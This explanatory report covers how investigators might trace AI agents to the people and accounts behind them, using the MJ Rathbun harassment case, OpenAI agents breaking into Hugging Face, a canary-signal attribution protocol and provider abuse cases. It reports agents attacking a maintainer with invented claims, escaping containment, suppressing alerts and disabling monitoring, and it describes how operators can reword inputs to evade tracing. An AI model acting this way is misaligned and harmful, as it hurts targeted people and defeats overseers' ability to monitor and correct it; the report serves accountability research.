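Demonetizing a channel doesn't necessarily remove YouTube's own incentive, because its terms of service let it show advertisements on channels outside the Partner Program and keep all the revenue. Google's slow response to Brown Brothers Media is consistent with the critics' view, but weak detection could equally explain it, and one network's advertising would make little difference to a company of Google's size.

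Stricter enforcement would also increase Google's power over publishers that depend on the company for income. On 7 October 2026 the News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade association, asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google's spam policies.

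## Two agents that caused harm and earned nothing

Some harmful agents have no income to cut off, unlike content farms, which advertising platforms can stop paying. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In July, experimental agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither operator is known to have earned anything from the harm, so an investigator would have had to trace the money spent on running the agents, which would have been difficult for MJ Rathbun and useless for the OpenAI agents.

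### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download the library about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Shambaugh rejected it. He had set the task aside as practice for new programmers, and the maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making.

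The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and personal information and published an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The article accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 11 February. The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

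In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The operator is not known to have earned money from any of this. Within two hours of the story spreading online, someone created a crypto token named after the agent, and could have profited by selling it as the price rose. Shambaugh thought the token was more likely created by opportunists with no connection to the operator.

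### How the operator came forward

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Nobody has to register to use it, and Shambaugh thought it would be "impossible" to find out whose computer an agent was running on. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

While he waited, Shambaugh asked readers to help him analyse the agent's activity. Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract it from GitHub, and Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the article about eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who was behind it. The agent's busiest hours didn't help either, because it was often responding to other people, so those hours probably reflected when American users were awake.

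Shambaugh also asked anyone who claimed the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys would have shown that the sender controlled the agent, without revealing their name.

The operator came forward six days after the attack, in an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared, and said they usually sent the agent only five to ten words at a time. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional". Shambaugh pointed out that the operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for those six days.

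The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or AI intimidate the agent, but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, guessed there was a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without instruction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. He gave evidence for each possibility. The agent's full logs might have shown which was right, but outsiders could see only what it had done in public.

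Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon stopped. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted to keep a public record. Closing the account on the first day would have disrupted the agent sooner but might have removed the activity data that he and Lehmann used.

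He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a "witch hunt". The AI Incident Database lists the operator as unknown.

### Which companies held a record

The operator had rented a server and switched between models from several providers, so at least one company had probably charged them. Shambaugh observed that the switching kept any one provider from seeing everything the agent did, which makes misuse harder to notice. But it wouldn't have hidden the operator from an investigator with subpoenas. Every provider that charged for its model would have had its own billing record, and one record with a real name would have been enough to identify the operator.

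A GitHub comment by the agent hints that its operator was watching the cost. The agent wrote that it had received guidance not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Model providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text. The comment is weak evidence because the agent was confused in it about who had deployed it, and some of the models may have been free to use.

| Company | What it probably held | Obstacle for Shambaugh |
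|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address, login times, network addresses | A free account would have no payment record |
| Server company | Customer name, payment method, network addresses | He didn't know which company it was |
| Model providers | Payment method, charges, perhaps prompts and answers | He knew neither the providers nor the accounts |

GitHub was the obvious place to start, because Shambaugh knew the account name. GitHub's login records might have shown the network address of the rented server, which would usually identify the server company. That company could then have given a payment method, and the bank behind the payment could have given a name. Shambaugh would have needed three subpoenas if GitHub, the server company and the bank had each insisted on one.

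The model providers would have been harder to approach, although technical tracing from an agent's behaviour to a provider's account could shorten the search.

### What a private victim can compel

Shambaugh's posts do not mention going to court. In the United States, someone who doesn't know whom to sue can file a case against "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena companies that may know the person's name. But the Constitution protects anonymous speech, so judges usually want to see evidence first. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a company executive to produce evidence for each element of a libel claim before she could unmask an anonymous critic. It then blocked her subpoena because it considered the critic's insults opinion, which generally isn't libel.

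Much of the article about Shambaugh was also opinion. A judge would be unlikely to treat the claim that he felt insecure as something he could prove false. The invented details would have given him a better case if they damaged his reputation. He would also have had to show some loss to make a lawsuit worth the cost, and he believed that his quick reply had limited the damage.

Even with permission, Shambaugh could have obtained only part of the evidence. American courts have generally read the federal law on stored communications to let providers give private litigants account data, but not the contents of messages. If the law treats prompts to a model the same way, he could have obtained a card number from a model provider, but not the operator's instructions. Once he had identified the operator, he could have demanded the instructions from them directly, but by then the operator had deleted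 the server. Police can require a provider to preserve its records, but a private person can only ask. Courts can punish people for destroying evidence they know a lawsuit will need, but only after someone has identified them.

A prosecutor could have gotten the account data more easily. But a single insulting article is unlikely to be a crime, so a prosecutor would probably have had no reason to ask for it.

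Knowing the operator's name would not have settled whether they were responsible. California limits the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but even there the operator could argue that nobody would expect a coding agent to attack a reviewer. The personality file weakens that argument somewhat, and the six days weaken it more, at least for any harm the agent did after the operator heard about the reaction.

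Shambaugh wants laws that make agents identifiable, make their operators liable and require platforms to enforce both. Such laws would have helped him if they had required GitHub to record who was behind the account. They would be less effective against agents that run open models on personal computers and publish on sites that ignore the rules.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. California says about 700 agents were involved and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They had accessed five customer datasets.

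OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator. It was running the agents on experimental models in its own research environment, so there was no customer's account, card number or API key for Hugging Face to trace. A subpoena for a customer's billing record would have produced nothing. OpenAI does pay for computing, but a bill for the whole company's research would not show which test had gone wrong.

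The two companies discovered the connection by comparing what they knew. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July, after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. Three days later, OpenAI identified an attack on its own research systems and began to cancel the login credentials involved. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in this investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, and announced this the next day.

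This took four days and required no court order, but it depended on OpenAI asking for help. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have called the victim, and Hugging Face would have had to identify the agents from its own evidence.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. At the conference, however, OpenAI said that its staff had found the problem in their own systems a day before they connected it to the attack. The difference matters because the state accuses OpenAI of poor monitoring. In both versions, OpenAI recognised its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had detected it.

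Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). If so, a criminal hacking case would be hard to bring, because such offences generally require intent, but a civil case can rest on carelessness or misleading statements.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state also named "Does 1-100", which lets it add defendants it has not yet identified.

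The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it knew its safeguards were inadequate and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The suit also claims that this testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta does not have to prove for either claim that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

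The complaint also alleges that the attack was one of many, and that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total alone is little evidence of the danger, since some incidents may have been minor. Judging them would require a description of each one, which California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide.

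Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders about selected incidents. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and would continue to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Companies can have legitimate reasons to redact documents, such as keeping security weaknesses secret, so the redactions don't prove that OpenAI was hiding misconduct.

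Pusateri added that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI also points out that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. That argument would not answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

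California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money, and give up any profits from those practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total (80 × 2 × $2,500). That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so the order to change its practices could matter more than the penalties. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

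Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

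### A known operator and missing records

Shambaugh did not know who was behind the agent, but California has known since July which company to sue. The state still lacks evidence of who approved the tests, what warnings they saw and whether the company's public assurances were true when it made them. Hugging Face's records can show what the agents did on its systems, but not what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

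In the advertising and streaming cases, prosecutors could get much of their evidence from banks and other companies that were not on trial, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its tests. The lawsuit gives California a stronger way to ask for that evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a party to hand them over and punish a refusal.

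Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during any of the incidents in the lawsuit, OpenAI may not have a complete record to hand over, even if it cooperates fully.

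## An experiment in tracing an agent to the account that pays for it

A model provider can have millions of customers, and its billing records are useless to an investigator who doesn't know which customer to ask about. OpenAI (2026) requires even government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which someone who has dealt only with an agent usually can't do.

*Who Owns This Agent?* is the first full treatment of this problem, which Chocron and colleagues call agent attribution. They propose giving the agent something distinctive to read, then asking the provider to search its logs for it.

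### What the victim and the provider each see

When the supplement agent from the invented case phones someone, that person hears only a sales pitch. The model provider has the account and the text of the conversation but can't see the phone call. A fraudulent conversation about joint pain may look much like a real pharmacy's in the provider's logs.

The same gap exists when nobody intended any harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. A police department that receives such a tip has its text and arrival time, but nothing that identifies an account. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim and the provider also each held half of the evidence.

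### How the protocol works

Chocron and colleagues put an authorised body between the victim and the provider. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or a company that runs internet infrastructure. The protocol has five steps:

1. The authorised body places one or more distinctive signals, which the researchers call canaries, in something the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent reads them.
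3. It sends the signals and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its logs for that window and ranks the sessions that contain enough of the signals. A session is one continuous run of exchanges with the model, such as a single conversation.
5. The provider reviews the matches. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the result on for investigation or legal process.

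The search takes place inside the provider, so the authorised body doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions. Operators don't have to register their agents in advance or cooperate.

Placing a signal is easy if the agent accepts messages. An investigator could phone the supplement line, and a maintainer could have reached MJ Rathbun through a comment on GitHub. If the agent chooses its own contacts, the authorised body has to predict where it will go next, leave a signal there and arrange for an alert when the agent reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal, so the body loses time but doesn't accuse anyone.

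### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text signal (a "lexical canary") is a string unlikely to appear anywhere else, such as an invented order number. The provider can find it with an ordinary text search, and a long random string will almost never match the wrong session. But the string may change before the model reads it. Speech recognition may transcribe an order number incorrectly, some agents summarise web pages first, and an operator can have software reword all incoming text.

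A meaning-based signal (a "semantic canary") is a property that survives rewording, such as the purpose of a web page or a caller's way of talking. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues used 30 habits of speech, including needlessly precise figures, Latin phrases and one analogy carried through a whole explanation. Many people have one of these habits, so the authorised body secretly picks several at random. The provider uses a trained classifier to look for sessions that contain most of them.

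Suppose an investigator phones the supplement line at 3 pm and works five habits from the list of 30 into the conversation. Suppose also that each habit occurs in a tenth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others, and that the provider handles 1,000 unrelated conversations in the two minutes around the call. A search for one habit would match about 100 of them. The chance that an unrelated conversation contains at least four of the five is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.00046, so a search for at least four would return about 0.5 false matches on average.

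If the investigator knew only the date of the call, the provider would have to search 720,000 conversations and could expect about 331 false matches. A match requires only four of the five habits, in case the agent's software removes one or the classifier misses one.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, with no model provider involved:

- **Conversations:** they generated 200,000 artificial conversations between a person and an agent, and had a language model work the signals into the person's side.
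- **Web pages:** they added signals to 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- **Hacking exercises:** they built an agent that tried to break into 15 practice websites, and hid signals in what the sites sent back.

The provider's search found every exact-text signal that reached the model in the conversations and hacking exercises. On web pages, whether a signal reached the model depended mainly on its location. Signals in visible text and file names reached it more often than those in hidden page data, and the best-placed signals did so more than 60 percent of the time even when a language model had extracted the page's content first.

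Meaning-based signals were less precise. The table gives results for five signals, with the false-match rates converted to matches per 1,000 unrelated inputs.

| Setting | Signals required | Found, no resistance | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 106 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 15 |
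| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 36 |

These false-match rates are a serious problem for anyone who wants a billing record. In a window of 1,000 unrelated conversations, the provider would probably flag the right one and 15 others, so each flagged conversation would have about a 6 percent chance of being the agent's. A prosecutor who subpoenaed all 16 accounts would obtain the payment details of up to 15 uninvolved customers.

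One reason is that real properties tend to occur together. In the hacking exercises, an average unmarked session triggered 6.3 of the classifier's 28 detectors, or about 22 percent. If the detectors had triggered independently at that rate, about 1 percent of unmarked sessions would have matched four of five signals, but 3.6 percent did.

Stricter settings produce fewer false matches but miss more agents. When a conversation contained nine signals and a match required at least six, false matches fell to 2 per 1,000 and detection fell to 79 percent. An investigator could also call twice with different signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, this would reduce 15 false matches to about 0.2 and still find the agent 93 percent of the time. But a business that runs similar conversations all day might match both times, and the researchers did not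 test this approach.

The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave the classifier more data. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

### The cost of searching

Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the units the model processes, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter.

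A large provider would have far more sessions to search. About 800 million people used ChatGPT at least weekly in October 2025, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* by the legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2025). If each of them started one session a week, about 80,000 sessions would begin every minute. At 2 false matches per 1,000 sessions, each minute of the window would add about 160 false matches. The provider could shorten the list by leaving out ordinary chat users and searching only customers who connect their own software to the model.

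An exact-text search on this scale looks feasible, since many computers can share the work. Meaning-based searches would need more computing because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window. The researchers suggest reusing the classifiers that providers already run to detect misuse, but did not measure how much computing this would need in a working service.

### Operators who try to avoid detection

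An operator who expects to be traced can use software to alter incoming material before it reaches the provider. General rewording made little difference to detection in web pages and hacking sessions, and reduced it in conversations from 96 to 83 percent. When the operator knew the full list of possible signals, but not which ones the investigator had chosen, targeted rewriting reduced detection in conversations to 19 percent.

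Chocron and colleagues argue that such rewriting also damages the agent's work, because the signals are part of the information it needs. The evidence for this is good for conversations. In a test with nine signals, the provider still found 85 percent of the marked conversations after targeted rewriting had removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, a loss that would keep a sales agent from selling much.

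The evidence from the hacking exercises is weaker. With six signals, targeted rewriting reduced the share the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent, and with seven, it reduced the share from 31 to 9 percent. But with five, the share rose from 21 to 25 percent. Each figure for five signals comes from about 28 sessions, too few to show a reliable effect in either direction.

A more drastic defence is to discard anything that might contain enough signals. In the tests, this meant throwing away 84 percent of ordinary conversations, 46 percent of web pages and 43 percent of hacking sessions. A company's customer service agent couldn't work that way, but a fraudulent agent that makes thousands of cheap calls might be able to.

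### Whether ordinary investigation is enough

Chocron and colleagues say investigators can already trace a single incident without their protocol. "The problem is throughput, not feasibility", they write. Their main evidence is the backlog in a US government database of software vulnerabilities. Reports of new vulnerabilities rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the agency responsible fell behind even though it processed a record number. But cataloguing software flaws is very different from finding suspects, and they give no figures for agent investigations that failed for lack of time.

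The Methbot and 3ve prosecutions support the claim about individual incidents, since investigators connected the fake visitors to named people without any such protocol. But those schemes took millions of dollars and left bank records in several countries. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which earns nothing, leaves far fewer records, and prosecutors rarely have a reason to trace it. So for most victims of small harms, tracing an agent isn't feasible even for a single incident.

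Serious cases can also stall. Brewster (2025) reports in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* that US agents spent a year trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse website, with little success. The administrator then told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT, including specific prompts and replies. Pfefferkorn describes how the government obtained a warrant for OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts and hand over its data, including any payment details. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Abdalla (2026) writes in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that the request helped solve the case.

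The suspect was a person, not an agent, but the warrant shows that a provider can find an account from text alone. It also shows that OpenAI's requirement to identify an account unambiguously can sometimes be met without a name or an email address.

Even a good protocol would save only part of the work. For each incident, the authorised body would still have to choose signals, reach the agent and contact several providers, and prosecutors would still need legal process to get the billing record. The earlier illustration assumed that each of four links between the act and a person held 80 percent of the time. Raising the first link to 96 percent would increase the chance of completing the chain from 41 to 49 percent.

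### Agents that have already stopped

A planted signal works only while the agent is running. But Chocron and colleagues note that any long, distinctive passage the agent has read can serve as an exact-text signal. So a victim who has kept an email they sent to the agent may already have a signal, if the provider's logs still cover the day the agent read it.

A provider could also search its logs for text the agent itself wrote, as the ChatGPT warrant shows. If a hosted model wrote MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh and the provider still had the logs, searching them for one paragraph of the article could have led to the account without anyone contacting the agent.

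Providers could also hide a customer identifier in the text their models produce, a technique called watermarking. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines a scheme that traces text to individual users, so Chocron and colleagues go too far when they say that watermarks can at best show which model wrote a text. In a simulation described in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a watermark identified the right user among 100,000 half the time, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. That result applies only to unaltered text, and the provider has to add the watermark before anything goes wrong.

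### When there are no logs to search

A search of either kind depends on what the provider has kept. For customers who connect their own software, OpenAI generally keeps logs of prompts and replies for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes such material within 30 days unless it needs to keep it to meet legal duties or enforce its rules, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Both companies can keep billing records for longer, but without the logs, investigators may not know which billing record to request.

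Some business customers have "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new system that checks these customers' activity for patterns of misuse but sends OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic tried to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for these customers. It dropped the requirement after they objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

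An anonymous fraudster is unlikely to get zero retention directly, because OpenAI has to approve each customer. But the fraudster could use a calling service that has it. Even if the model provider kept full logs, its search would then lead to the calling service, which would have to search its own records for the customer. An individual's account may also be in a stolen or false name.

The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model themselves. Chocron and colleagues argue that most operators, including criminals, prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets. But simpler crimes may not need the best models. The researchers' own hacking agent used a small open model and solved 46 percent of the unmarked exercises, and their experiments ran on a single graphics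 card. If an operator runs the model on a rented computer, investigators can still look for a payment to the hosting company.

### Who should be allowed to ask

A signal search covers the sessions of everyone who used the model during the window, and those sessions can contain other people's secrets as well as the customer's. Abdalla reports a warning that agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login details. If a search produces 16 matches, someone at the provider will probably have to read parts of all 16 to find the right one.

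Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that US law already requires the government to get a warrant for prompts and replies. But an ordinary warrant names a suspect's account, while a signal search starts with a clue and looks for people who match it. Lawyers call a warrant for this kind of search a reverse warrant. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data in this way. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in that case was valid, and did not rule on searches of AI logs.

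Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant acceptable because it described one specific prompt and two long replies, which made a false match very unlikely. A request based on an exact-text signal would be similar. A request for everyone whose conversation had three of five habits of speech would be much harder to justify, so a court is most likely to reject the signals that work best against a hostile operator.

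Private companies wouldn't need a warrant to ask. If a platform complained to a provider, the provider could search its own logs and stop the agent by suspending the account, without telling the platform whose it was. But a shop could also plant signals on its pages to find out who was comparing its prices, or a company could use them against a journalist's research agent. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authorised requests, limit their number, record them for audit and review each match before acting. They leave open who would authorise the requesters.

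They also want providers to keep each request secret from the operator. This conflicts with OpenAI's practice, which is to notify users unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive.

Providers may also decide that they don't want to be able to answer such requests. Pfefferkorn writes that after Google began complying with location warrants, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

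## Stolen keys and false accounts at model providers

A model provider that finds the account behind a harmful agent may still have the wrong name. If the operator used a stolen API key, the bill goes to the key's owner, who is also a victim. If the operator bought access from a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, who may have signed up under an invented name. Microsoft and Anthropic have described several such cases since 2025. Payment records helped show which accounts were connected, but the companies relied mostly on other evidence to identify the people behind them.

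### What a provider knows about its customers

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details, and pay for most services. They must meet extra criteria to use the OpenAI models. Azure treats any request that carries a customer's API key as the customer's own.

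Microsoft stores prompts and results for up to 30 days, although some customers can get an exemption. Software checks them for prohibited content and signs of abuse, and employees can review what it flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. If the key was stolen, the email goes to the victim, who can cancel the key, which stops the thief from using it but doesn't identify them.

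It is hard to tell how often providers close accounts for misuse or learn who was responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that the company disrupted the activity in every case described. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical. It gives the groups responsible code names, sometimes adding a company name or an online alias. It also shares findings with authorities, so it may know more names than it publishes.

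### How Storm-2139 used other people's accounts

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibited. The keys had been stolen, and the victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft conceded in its complaint that it didn't know exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), posted the same day, explains that the group collected exposed login details from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them.

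Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools. Others adapted them and supplied access, often at several price levels. Users made the images, many of which were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented.

The user's program sent each request to a relay server, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. Azure treated the request as coming from the customer whose key was stolen. Microsoft could see the relay's connection but not the user's, and any money the user paid went to the person selling access. Microsoft's billing records therefore listed companies that had nothing to do with the images.

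Those records could still help a victim notice unexplained charges. Microsoft could also use them to check whether requests on several victims' accounts came through the same relay, but neither step would identify anyone by name. The complaint values the stolen service at more than $5,000, which meets the minimum loss for a civil claim under the federal hacking law, and leaves the full damages to be proven at trial.

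People made these images by typing prompts, but software that attacks other organisations can run on a stolen key too. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took AI keys from their targets. One attacker used such a key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The billing record for those three weeks would have led an investigator to an earlier victim of the same group.

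### How Microsoft found names without the bill

Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. The case dates from 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025.

The lawsuit then produced evidence. Microsoft was monitoring the group's communication channels, where members speculated about who the John Does were. An anonymous poster claimed that a member called "Fiz" had leaked their real first name on two programming sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with that first name. Microsoft also reports that suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and alleged that the people behind it might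 have stolen millions of dollars' worth of service.

Ten weeks after filing the case, Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, whom it identified as Fiz, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. In the complaint, Microsoft connects them to particular websites, published code, relays and stolen keys, and says it identified Fiz through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the legal power to demand evidence in a lawsuit, so other companies may have supplied account data. The group's relay sent traffic through the internet company Cloudflare and stored images on an Amazon server, and both companies keep records of their customers.

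The evidence Microsoft describes publicly consists mainly of aliases, websites, code and messages, not payments. Some of it comes from anonymous tips, whose senders had a reason to shift the blame and could have falsely named someone else. Microsoft presumably checked the tips against its other evidence, but its accusations remain allegations.

Microsoft found out less about the users than about the people who built the service. It describes seven users, four by alias and three only by apparent country of residence (Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark). It also does not name someone who supplied part of the infrastructure from Austria.

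Microsoft withheld the name of another defendant, whom it had identified as a resident of Illinois. It dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the group to American and foreign law enforcement.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, reports that the seizure cut off the group's revenue. As of July 2026, the entry mentioned no arrest or judgment. Microsoft would probably have added one, as it has for other groups on the list. In September 2025, Microsoft obtained a court order against RaccoonO365, which sold kits for stealing passwords, and arrests followed in Nigeria that December. An Egyptian court sentenced members of a similar operation, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison in February 2026, about 15 months after Microsoft acted against it.

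The Storm-2139 defendants live in four countries, which makes similar results harder to achieve. An American civil judgment would have little force in Iran, for example. The seizure disrupted the business without Microsoft having to solve that problem.

### The accounts that Anthropic tied to Chinese AI companies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 false accounts to get around this restriction and have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

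Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects that these companies distilled its models secretly, on a huge scale and in breach of its terms.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). According to Lawfare, the letter's figures were more than 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September threat report accused seven companies, including the original three, and gave totals for five of them.

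| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools; over 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No total given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 used over ten days |
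| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Unless Anthropic later found traffic it had missed in June, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is possible, since the reported peak was nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean the campaign stayed fairly close to its peak for eight weeks.

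The account totals also measure different things. The June letter's total includes every account used over about six weeks, while the September report's 3,500 includes only those in use at the peak. Some networks served several companies at once, so their accounts can't be divided exactly among the accused.

### What payment details added

At its peak, Alibaba sent up to about 850 exchanges a day through each account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six a day for each. Volume alone would not distinguish such an account from an ordinary customer's. Anthropic had to find connections between accounts before it could detect a campaign.

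Payment details are one way to link false accounts. Suppose 250 cards pay for 5,000 accounts. Each account may seem normal on its own, but a provider that sorts them by card finds 250 groups of about 20. It can then check whether accounts in several groups send similar requests at the same times.

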